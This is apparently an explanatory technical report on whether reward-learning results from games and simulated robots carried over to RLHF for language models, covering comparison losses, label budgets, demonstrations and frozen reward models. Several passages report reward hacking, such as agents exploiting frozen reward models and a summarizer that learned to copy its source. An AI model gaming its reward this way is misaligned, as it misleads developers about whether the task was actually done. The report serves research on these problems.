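# Which reward-learning findings from control benchmarks survived the move to language models

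## What reward learning is and how control benchmarks differ from language models

Reward learning is a way to train an AI system on a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer has to write the rule that produces those numbers. This is easy for a board game, because the rules define winning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The programmer would have to define "well scrambled" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often leads to behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted. In reward learning, people instead look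 at what the agent does and say which behaviour they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

Researchers developed the method largely on video games and simulated robots. From about 2019 they applied it to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) uses that name for any method that combines collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing a policy. It lists pretraining as an optional step before these three, so the definition covers training both a hopping robot and a chatbot. But many of the best-known findings about the procedure come from work on games and robots between roughly 2017 and 2023. Whether each finding holds for language models must be checked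 separately, taking into account how the two settings differ.

### The reward-learning loop

The loop trains two networks, a policy that chooses the agent's actions and a reward model that gives a numerical score to what the agent does. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in the environment while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its total score. A person looks at pairs of one- to two-second clips of the resulting behaviour and picks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the comparisons gathered so far, and its updated scores are used to train the policy. People continue to compare clips of new behaviour as the policy changes.

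A comparison reveals only which of two clips is better, whereas the policy needs a number at every step. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each clip has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one clip is a logistic function of the difference in scores. Let $R_1$ be the sum of the reward model's outputs over all the steps of clip 1, and $R_2$ the same sum for clip 2. Then the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

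$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

Suppose the rewards in the first clip sum to 3 and those in the second sum to 2. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ is about 7.4, the model's predicted probability that a judge picks the first clip is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73.

To fit the reward model, the training algorithm minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which adds up over all comparisons how badly the predictions missed:

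$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[ \mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1) \right].$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the reverse holds if they chose clip 2, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, if the person chose clip 1, and $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, if they chose clip 2. An unexpected judgement therefore changes the scores more than an expected one.

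The formula uses only differences in score. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every item's score leaves every probability unchanged, so sums of 103 and 102 would give 0.73 again. A reward model's raw output has no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trained on it. They also changed the formula to assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The original formula implies that judges almost never err when one clip is far better than the other, but tired or careless people do make mistakes on obvious pairs. The change lowers the example's 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

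### Gridworlds, Atari games and simulated robots

A control benchmark is a simulated task in which an agent acts over many steps. Most of the early findings came from three families of these benchmarks.

Gridworlds are the simplest control benchmarks. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of them on boards of at most ten by ten cells. The agent can move left, right, up or down, for at most 100 steps. It typically loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal cell. Each environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. In some environments, this function deliberately differs from the reward the agent sees. The visible reward, which training optimizes, is then a proxy reward, and the hidden function represents the true reward. Leike and colleagues valued the simplicity of gridworlds because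 it keeps confounding factors out of an experiment. However, their agents trained on hand-written rewards. The suite omits reward learning problems because these proved harder to specify as gridworlds.

Atari games are harder and more varied. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues released software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, into reinforcement learning problems. The agent sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score since the last frame. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied, interesting and not made by the experimenter, and commercial games met all three requirements. The benchmark became a standard. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) lists Deep Q-Networks, the first algorithm to reach human-level control in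 a large fraction of the games, among the benchmark's successes.

For robots, researchers mostly used MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact. Google DeepMind's *Overview* describes it as a general-purpose physics engine, software that computes how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch. When DeepMind (2021) bought MuJoCo and announced plans to make it free, it praised the engine for handling contact accurately and quickly. A typical task is the hopper, a torso on a single leg that moves in two dimensions. According to Farama's *Hopper*, the task's documentation page, the agent sets three torques, at the thigh, leg and foot, for up to 1,000 steps, and the episode normally ends early if the robot falls. At each step, the agent earns 1 point for keeping the robot upright plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. A hopper that moves at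 two metres per second with all its motors at full strength earns 1 + 2 − 0.003, or 2.997.

Experiments on control benchmarks run quickly and cost little. Bellemare and colleagues could run games at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of human play. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $25 for computing and about $36 for 5,000 human labels, priced at the US minimum wage.

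When the true reward is known, a program can replace the human judges. It adds up the true reward in each of two clips and instantly reports the clip with the higher total as the preferred one. The reward model sees only these comparisons, never the true reward. After training, researchers can measure exactly how much true reward the policy earns. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) cite both the speed of simulated judges and the ability to measure the outcome as reasons for using them in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. They also object to judges who are always right. Their simulated judges include one who picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, one who gives more weight to the end of a clip, and one who skips pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.

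### The loop on a language model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) were among the first to apply the loop to large pretrained language models. They argued that people often express complicated values in words, so reward learning would have to work on language to be useful in practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then used the loop to train models that summarize Reddit posts, and their procedure shows the usual order of steps.

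They started with a model that had already learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate summaries that people had written. The fine-tuned model was both the starting policy and the fixed reference policy against which they measured later change. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the human authors, and asked people which of two was better. The reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. They trained it with the same Bradley-Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used, but with one score for a whole summary instead of a sum over the steps of a clip. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write summaries with high scores.

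The reward in that last stage contains a second term. For a post $x$ and a summary $y$ it is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ a number that sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to write a given summary, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the summary loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's output distribution has moved. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy's writing varied and to hold it near the kind of text on which the reward model had trained.

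Whether a language model takes one step or many depends partly on how the process is described. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000, and the text so far as the state. Lambert treats the whole response as one action that ends the episode, and the next prompt is unrelated. Both descriptions fit the same training run. In either case, the reward model scores only the finished text, and nothing in the environment changes on its own between tokens, as a ball or robot might in a control benchmark.

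The true reward is harder to measure for language models than in control benchmarks. Chaudhari and colleagues call it the "oracular" reward, the function assumed to govern people's judgements, and note that nobody has access to it in practice. A higher score from the reward model is weak evidence that the policy improved, because the reward model may be wrong about exactly the responses the policy has learned to produce. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones. Others used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and trained a smaller one on its labels.

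Lambert tabulates several contrasts between standard reinforcement learning and RLHF. The table below includes some of them and adds the true reward, the source of the labels and the penalty.

| Feature | Typical control benchmark | Typical language-model experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random weights | Pretrained on text, usually with supervised fine-tuning |
| Length of the task | Many steps, each of which changes the next situation | One response to one prompt |
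| What the reward scores | Each step | The whole response |
| True reward | Known: a game score or a written formula | Unknown: human judges or a gold reward model stand in |
| Source of labels | Mostly a program that reads the true reward, sometimes people | Mostly people or another language model, sometimes a program |
| Penalty for leaving the reference policy | Usually none | Usually a KL penalty |

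Both columns have exceptions. One of the methods that Lee and colleagues tested lets a robot explore without any reward before the first comparison, so its policy is no longer random when the judging starts. Ziegler and colleagues built a language task with a known reward. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive a text was, and a simulated judge always chose the continuation with the higher score. Language-model training has also changed since then. Lambert describes recipes with several stages, including one that uses RLHF and another that uses verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a known answer to a mathematics problem. A coding agent that works through many steps before its code is run against unit tests starts from a pretrained model, as in the right-hand column, but is closer to the left-hand column in some other respects.

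### What counts as replication

This report gives each control-benchmark finding one of four verdicts on whether it holds for language models. The finding *replicated* if an experiment varied the same factor, measured true reward or a reasonable stand-in for it, and got the same qualitative result. It *replicated in altered form* if the central effect appeared with a different size or shape, or only under some new condition, such as the absence of a KL penalty. It *did not replicate* if an experiment capable of detecting the effect found nothing, or found the opposite. The verdict is *not properly tested* if nobody has run such an experiment, or if the existing ones measured something else or changed too many things at once. A null result from a weak experiment also gets this last verdict.

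Moving a technique from control benchmarks to language models usually changes too much at once. A typical Atari experiment and a typical chatbot experiment differ on all six rows of the table. Suppose a technique helps an Atari agent that starts from random weights and learns from simulated labels, but does nothing for a chatbot. Pretraining may have made the technique unnecessary, noise in the human labels may have hidden its effect, or the KL penalty may already have been doing the same job. The failed experiment is equally consistent with all three explanations.

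A successful replication is somewhat more informative than a failed one, which shows only that at least one of the six changes mattered. If an effect reappears after all six features have changed, it probably does not depend heavily on any one of them, although a similar-looking result can have a different cause.

Changing fewer features at a time makes it easier to isolate their effects. Lee and colleagues altered their simulated judges in one respect at a time for this reason, and the sentiment task of Ziegler and colleagues keeps the language model but uses a known reward and simulated labels, as in a game. Even single changes can mislead when two features depend on each other. A penalty for leaving the reference policy makes sense only if that policy is worth staying close to, so testing the penalty on an agent with random weights does not reliably predict its effect on a pretrained model.

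## Learning a task from comparisons and demonstrations

The most basic finding from control benchmarks is that reward learning works with an amount of human time that a research team can provide. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that people could train simulated robots and game-playing agents by comparing short clips for a few hours at most. Their experiments also supported the narrower claims that comparisons make better labels than numerical scores and that a few thousand comparisons are enough. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added a third, that some tasks also need demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. The basic finding carried over to language models, but the three narrower claims need to be assessed separately.

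### Training from clips

Christiano and colleagues hid the reward from the agent in eight MuJoCo robot tasks and seven Atari games. Labellers, mostly contractors, read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. They made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment.

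The researchers also removed a source of unintended information from the benchmarks. A hopper episode ends early if the hopper falls, so the agent can learn something about the task even if it never sees a reward. The researchers replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

With 700 human comparisons, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than agents that saw the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives credit to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward later, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. The labellers had instructions to prefer clips in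 which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than the simple bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

The games were harder. Agents trained on simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched agents trained on the game score in BeamRider and Pong, got close more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up in Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. In Enduro, a racing game, human comparisons worked better than the game score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car and so rarely earns points, but people rewarded any progress towards passing. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences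 between the results from human and simulated comparisons are weak evidence.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", researchers also taught the hopper to do repeated backflips, which the benchmark does not reward, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot, the Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro car to stay level with other cars. There was no true reward to measure, so the evidence is videos of the agents, and the researchers did the labelling themselves.

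Separate runs tested comparisons against scores. In one condition, a program compared two clips as usual. In the other, it reported the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the MuJoCo tasks, comparisons worked much better. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varied so widely that the numbers were hard to predict. On Atari they had clipped the rewards, so the model effectively predicted only the sign, and neither kind of label was consistently better. Because a program supplied the labels in both conditions, the experiment tests only which labels a network learns from more easily, not which labels people give more reliably. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent with them, but the paper reports this from experience, without a measurement.

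They also tried single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, but would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Past a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the experiments used the shortest length at which this was true.

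### Games that need demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues addressed two weaknesses of this method. An agent that explores at random reaches few interesting situations, so people have little to compare. Comparisons also provide little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of human work. To address both problems, the researchers first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. They then applied the usual loop of comparisons and reinforcement learning, collecting new labels throughout training.

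"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" tested nine games. Six came from the earlier paper "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences." It added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones had half, a quarter or a sixth as many. A program that read the game score made most of the comparisons.

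The agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye from comparisons alone, probably because every pair of clips is a tie if the agent never scores, which leaves the reward model nothing to learn from. Demonstrations greatly improved results on both games, and on Hero and Qbert. In Qbert, the shortest schedule, about 1,100 labels, gave better results with demonstrations than the full 6,800 labels did without them. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations made little difference in most of the other games, and they worsened results in Enduro because the expert played it rather badly.

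Combining comparisons and demonstrations also beat imitation alone, in seven of nine games according to the abstract and in every game except Private Eye according to the results section. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged the policy learned by imitation unless the researchers also generated automatic labels that ranked clips of the expert above clips of the agent.

Human labels did worse in this study than in the first one. They beat simulated labels only in Beamrider and were clearly inferior in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The labellers had tried to encourage promising exploration, but their labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Rewarding apparent progress can also help, as it did in Enduro in 2017.

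### Language models from 2019 to 2022

Three OpenAI projects applied the method to language models. The models they trained are long out of date, but their experiments remain useful because people judged the results directly.

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two style tasks, labellers read a passage from a book with four possible continuations and picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive. With 5,000 such choices and no written examples of the desired style, training produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

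In their summarization experiments, which used 60,000 labels, the model learned to produce what labellers preferred, but the labels did not measure what the researchers wanted. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. The model had learned to copy, taking 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles straight from the source. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. On Reddit summaries, labellers made the same four-way choice as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

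Stiennon and colleagues repeated the Reddit task in 2020 with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and 64,832 comparisons. They supervised the labellers much more closely, and the labellers now agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, it was about 65% after correcting for the length of its summaries, which were longer. The team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for the imitating models, so part of the gap may reflect the extra human effort rather than the use of comparisons.

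Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from one task to almost anything a user might ask. To make their InstructGPT models, they first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. About 40 contractors provided the human data. Labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt gave 6 to 36. The whole set contained between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, though those from the same ranking overlap heavily.

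Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training on demonstrations worked better than careful prompting, and adding reinforcement learning improved the results further.

The basic finding therefore replicated. People can teach a language model a task that they can recognize but not specify, and other people prefer the result. The copying in the summaries shows, as the games did, that the quality of the result is limited by how people judge it.

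### Whether comparisons still beat scores

It is hard to test whether comparisons or scores work better for language models because datasets usually contain only one or the other, for different prompts and responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both for the same pairs of responses. Annotators first scored each response on a five-point scale, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The team trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

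A model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0. One trained on plain comparisons, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, reached 91.5. The difference nearly vanished when the comparisons carried their strength. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the modified loss is

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ is 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths. With a score difference of 1, a "slightly better" pair adds 0.31 to the loss and a "much better" pair adds 0.94, so clear preferences change the model more. This version reached 92.7. Training on scores first and comparisons afterwards gave 93.7, so each kind of label held something that the other lacked. For example, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs to which they had given equal scores.

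This test would have detected an advantage as large as the one on MuJoCo, but it has two weaknesses. The annotators scored both responses just before comparing them, so the judgements were not independent. And RewardBench measures the reward model's accuracy, whereas Christiano and colleagues measured the trained agent's performance.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that people's ratings and rankings of the same responses disagreed 58% of the time. When judging trained policies, people favoured the one whose reward model had learned from the type of feedback they were giving, whether ratings or rankings. Evaluation by pairwise comparison, the most common kind, may therefore overstate the benefit of training on comparisons.

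Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proving that no algorithm given only which response won can always find the best available model. Suppose that model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B polishes the wording on two others, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two comparisons out of three, yet model A is far better. If all three improvements were worth the same, the comparison results would be the same, but model B would be the right choice. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose the winner, but nearly everyone will reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so this frequency doesn't show how much worse the medical advice is.

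This problem may be much worse for language models than for robots. Christiano and colleagues compared clips that generally began in different situations, so their labels held some information about which situations mattered more. In language-model training, the two responses almost always answer the same prompt, so the labels don't connect one prompt to another.

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected answers from five people for each of more than 25,000 pairs. Labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons, but this test favoured the first model, since only it had trained on amounts. The more relevant result is that policies trained with the amounts scored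 higher on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers to difficult requests. The labels still compare two responses, so these results support adding strength of preference to comparisons rather than scoring each response alone.

When language models do the judging, absolute scores can be more reliable than comparisons. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added distracting features to weaker responses to test whether an AI judge would change its verdict. Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in 9%. However, *TrustRoboReward* (2026) tested reward models for robots against human ratings on 1,000 examples, and every model's judgments matched the human ratings more closely on pairs than on single scores. The best model reached a correlation of 0.55 on pairs and 0.42 on single scores.

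Current practice mixes scores and comparisons. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the scores determine the winner of each pair. The reward models in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compare responses directly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that datasets increasingly record more than a binary choice, and proposes a loss with learned thresholds between the levels of preference.

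The large advantage of comparisons on MuJoCo did not replicate in language models. The results are closer to those on Atari, where there was no consistent winner. One plausible reason is that a five-point scale, like a clipped game score, removes the wide variation in size that made the robots' rewards hard to predict. A matched test on trained policies, with several kinds of judge, could still change this conclusion.

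### Whether a few thousand labels are enough

In early work on language models, a few thousand human labels were enough to teach simple preferences about style. Ziegler and colleagues found similar results with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels, and worse results only below 5,000. They suggest that style needs little data because a pretrained model can already learn to recognize sentiment from a handful of examples. Their policy trained on two million continuations, so 5,000 labels amounted to one for every 400 continuations, or 0.25%, which is below the 1% that Christiano and colleagues reported.

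Summarization needed more labels, although how many more is unclear. One model was trained on 60,000 labels, or one for every 33 training episodes, and another on 30,000. The model with more labels won on news articles, 62% to 38%, but lost on Reddit posts, 40% to 60%, which suggests that noise swamped the effect of the extra labels. Stiennon and colleagues instead measured reward model accuracy, using between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points, so an eightfold increase added little more than 3 points. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points.

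The best evidence since then that small datasets can work comes from Wang and colleagues. Their training set had only 6,766 pairs, yet their best reward model ranked first of more than 140 on RewardBench in October 2024. A policy trained against it rose from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena-Hard. However, the dataset took far more than 6,766 human judgements to build. Most pairs had three to five annotators, and the team discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much or showed no clear preference. The full collection must have contained roughly 10,000 pairs and 30,000 individual judgements. The policy also started from a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so the labels refined an existing skill.

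Other developers use far more labels because they no longer pay people for each one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another of the company's language models. The company asked that model about each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. For safety, it used responses to 106,000 prompts, each labeled individually as "safe" or "unsafe". *ActiveUltraFeedback* also replaces human annotators with a language model to reduce costs. The number of such labels is therefore a poor measure of how much human time a task requires.

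The claim *replicated in altered form*. A few thousand careful comparisons can change a language model's style or improve a model that already follows instructions. The experiments do not show that a few thousand would turn a raw pretrained model into a general assistant, and InstructGPT used many more.

### Whether demonstrations must come first

After InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning became the usual order, but there was less evidence that the first step was necessary than its popularity suggests. Ziegler and colleagues had already trained summarizers with and without it. Starting from supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of copied sentences from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% on news articles. But the summaries became less accurate. They found 11 of 30 Reddit summaries free of unsupported statements, against 26 of 30 for the model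 that mostly copied. Labellers 80% of the time preferred the model that mostly copied, so by their standard the demonstrations had made the summaries worse.

DeepSeek ran a much larger test with R1-Zero, which it trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning. The training questions came from mathematics, programming and logic, where a program could check the answer. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model because it had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs.

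For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Ignoring the format reward, suppose one of the 16 answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The correct answer then has an $A_i$ of about +3.9, and each wrong one has about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every $r_i$ equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, much as an agent that never scores learns nothing from Montezuma's Revenge.

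R1-Zero rarely had that problem on questions of moderate difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and by the end of training it solved 77.9%. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, there is about a 93% chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. DeepSeek attributes the model's ability to produce plausible solutions to the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining data, and adds that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. So although R1-Zero skipped the separate demonstration stage, its pretraining data included many worked solutions.

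R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read and performed poorly on writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek restored demonstrations for R1, its finished product. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and then applied reinforcement learning. A second round of fine-tuning followed, on about 800,000 samples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Many of these samples were the model's own best answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

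DeepSeek published scores for the intermediate models. The middle column below is the fairest test of demonstrations, because that model was trained only on the first set of examples and then with reinforcement learning on reasoning.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero: no demonstrations | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
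| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

Demonstrations brought large gains in following instructions and answering open-ended requests, and a smaller gain in programming. They brought none in mathematics or science, where R1-Zero outscored the middle model on all three tests and the finished R1 on two. DeepSeek argues that imitation can limit a model because people's written solutions often leave out the steps in which they check and reconsider. The comparison is imperfect because the middle model also received a reward for keeping to one language, which lowered performance slightly.

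The finding by Ibarz and colleagues *replicated in altered form*. In both settings, demonstrations are necessary only when the starting policy almost never does anything worth rewarding. This is often true of an Atari agent with random weights, but much less often of a pretrained language model. Demonstrations still teach a language model to answer in a usable way, which a check on the final answer does not teach.

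R1-Zero answers only part of the original question, because it learned from verifiable rewards, whereas Ibarz and colleagues used comparisons. DeepSeek did not attempt the same experiment on tasks without a reliable check, such as writing. For those, it used human annotation to create examples for supervised fine-tuning and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

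## Fresh human feedback against a frozen reward model

In the original reward-learning loop, people keep comparing clips until training ends, so labellers have to be available the whole time. Collecting all the comparisons first and training the reward model once is easier, but it often failed on control benchmarks. When the reward model stopped receiving labels on the policy's current behaviour, the policy learned to exploit the model's errors.

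### Frozen labels in games

Christiano and colleagues tested their usual method against a version that used only comparisons from the beginning of training. Agents trained on these early comparisons performed poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and rallied with the opponent endlessly, repeating the same sequence of shots. Simulated judges supplied the labels, about as many as in the main experiments, so human error can't explain the result.

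Christiano and colleagues blame the change in the agent's occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time. A reward model that has seen only early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximizes this part can behave bizarrely. An untrained Pong agent loses most points, so its clips probably contain plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but very little about winning a point. In the usual method, only a quarter of the robot comparisons came from the untrained policy. For the games, the reward model trained on the latest 3,000 labels, which gave new behaviour enough weight.

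For each of their nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues took the final reward model from the most successful run, which had received labels throughout, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with live labels in any game, although having a finished reward model from the first step should have made its task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

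With live labels, people can correct such exploits. Once a fruitless trick becomes common, it appears in the clips, and the labellers mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop while predicted reward rose during ordinary training, especially with noisy labels, but these episodes were temporary. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. This evidence is limited, because they show one run for each of the three games and don't report a similar collapse in the other six.

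### Which behaviour the labels cover

A reward model can train one agent successfully and then fail with the next. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains that machine learning models usually predict well only on inputs like those they trained on, but a reward model should be accurate even in states the agent has never visited. A new agent may visit many states that the first one passed through quickly or avoided.

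*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested how well learned reward models train new policies on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. Each reward-learning run used 2,000 simulated comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the policy trained between rounds, so total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They ran reward learning ten times at each setting, froze the resulting reward models and trained five new policies on each. When the original policies trained longer between rounds, they earned more true reward, but the new policies earned less.

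The clips may explain this result. In an example from the 8-million-step runs, most clips showed the robot already moving well, while those in an example from the 1-million-step runs ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the first reward model overfitted to good running and had little data on the transition from low to high reward. It could still guide a policy that already ran well, but not one that started with random movements, which it guided poorly. This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't add the missing clips and repeat the experiment.

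The effect also did not appear in their simplest environment, a ten-by-ten gridworld in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a corner. Longer training eventually moved the learned reward function further from the true one, by a standard distance measure, but new policies did no worse. McKinney and colleagues think a gridworld may leave little room for a gradual decline, because the policy either finds the best behaviour under the learned reward in every round, in which case a new policy will find it too, or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether.

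These experiments suggest that new labels should be added to old ones rather than replace them. The Pong agents lacked labels on good play, and the new HalfCheetah policies lacked labels on bad movement. McKinney and colleagues point out that the missing HalfCheetah labels are harmless if developers need only the original policy. The gap matters when developers want to reuse the reward model, for example to train a different network.

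### Two meanings of "online"

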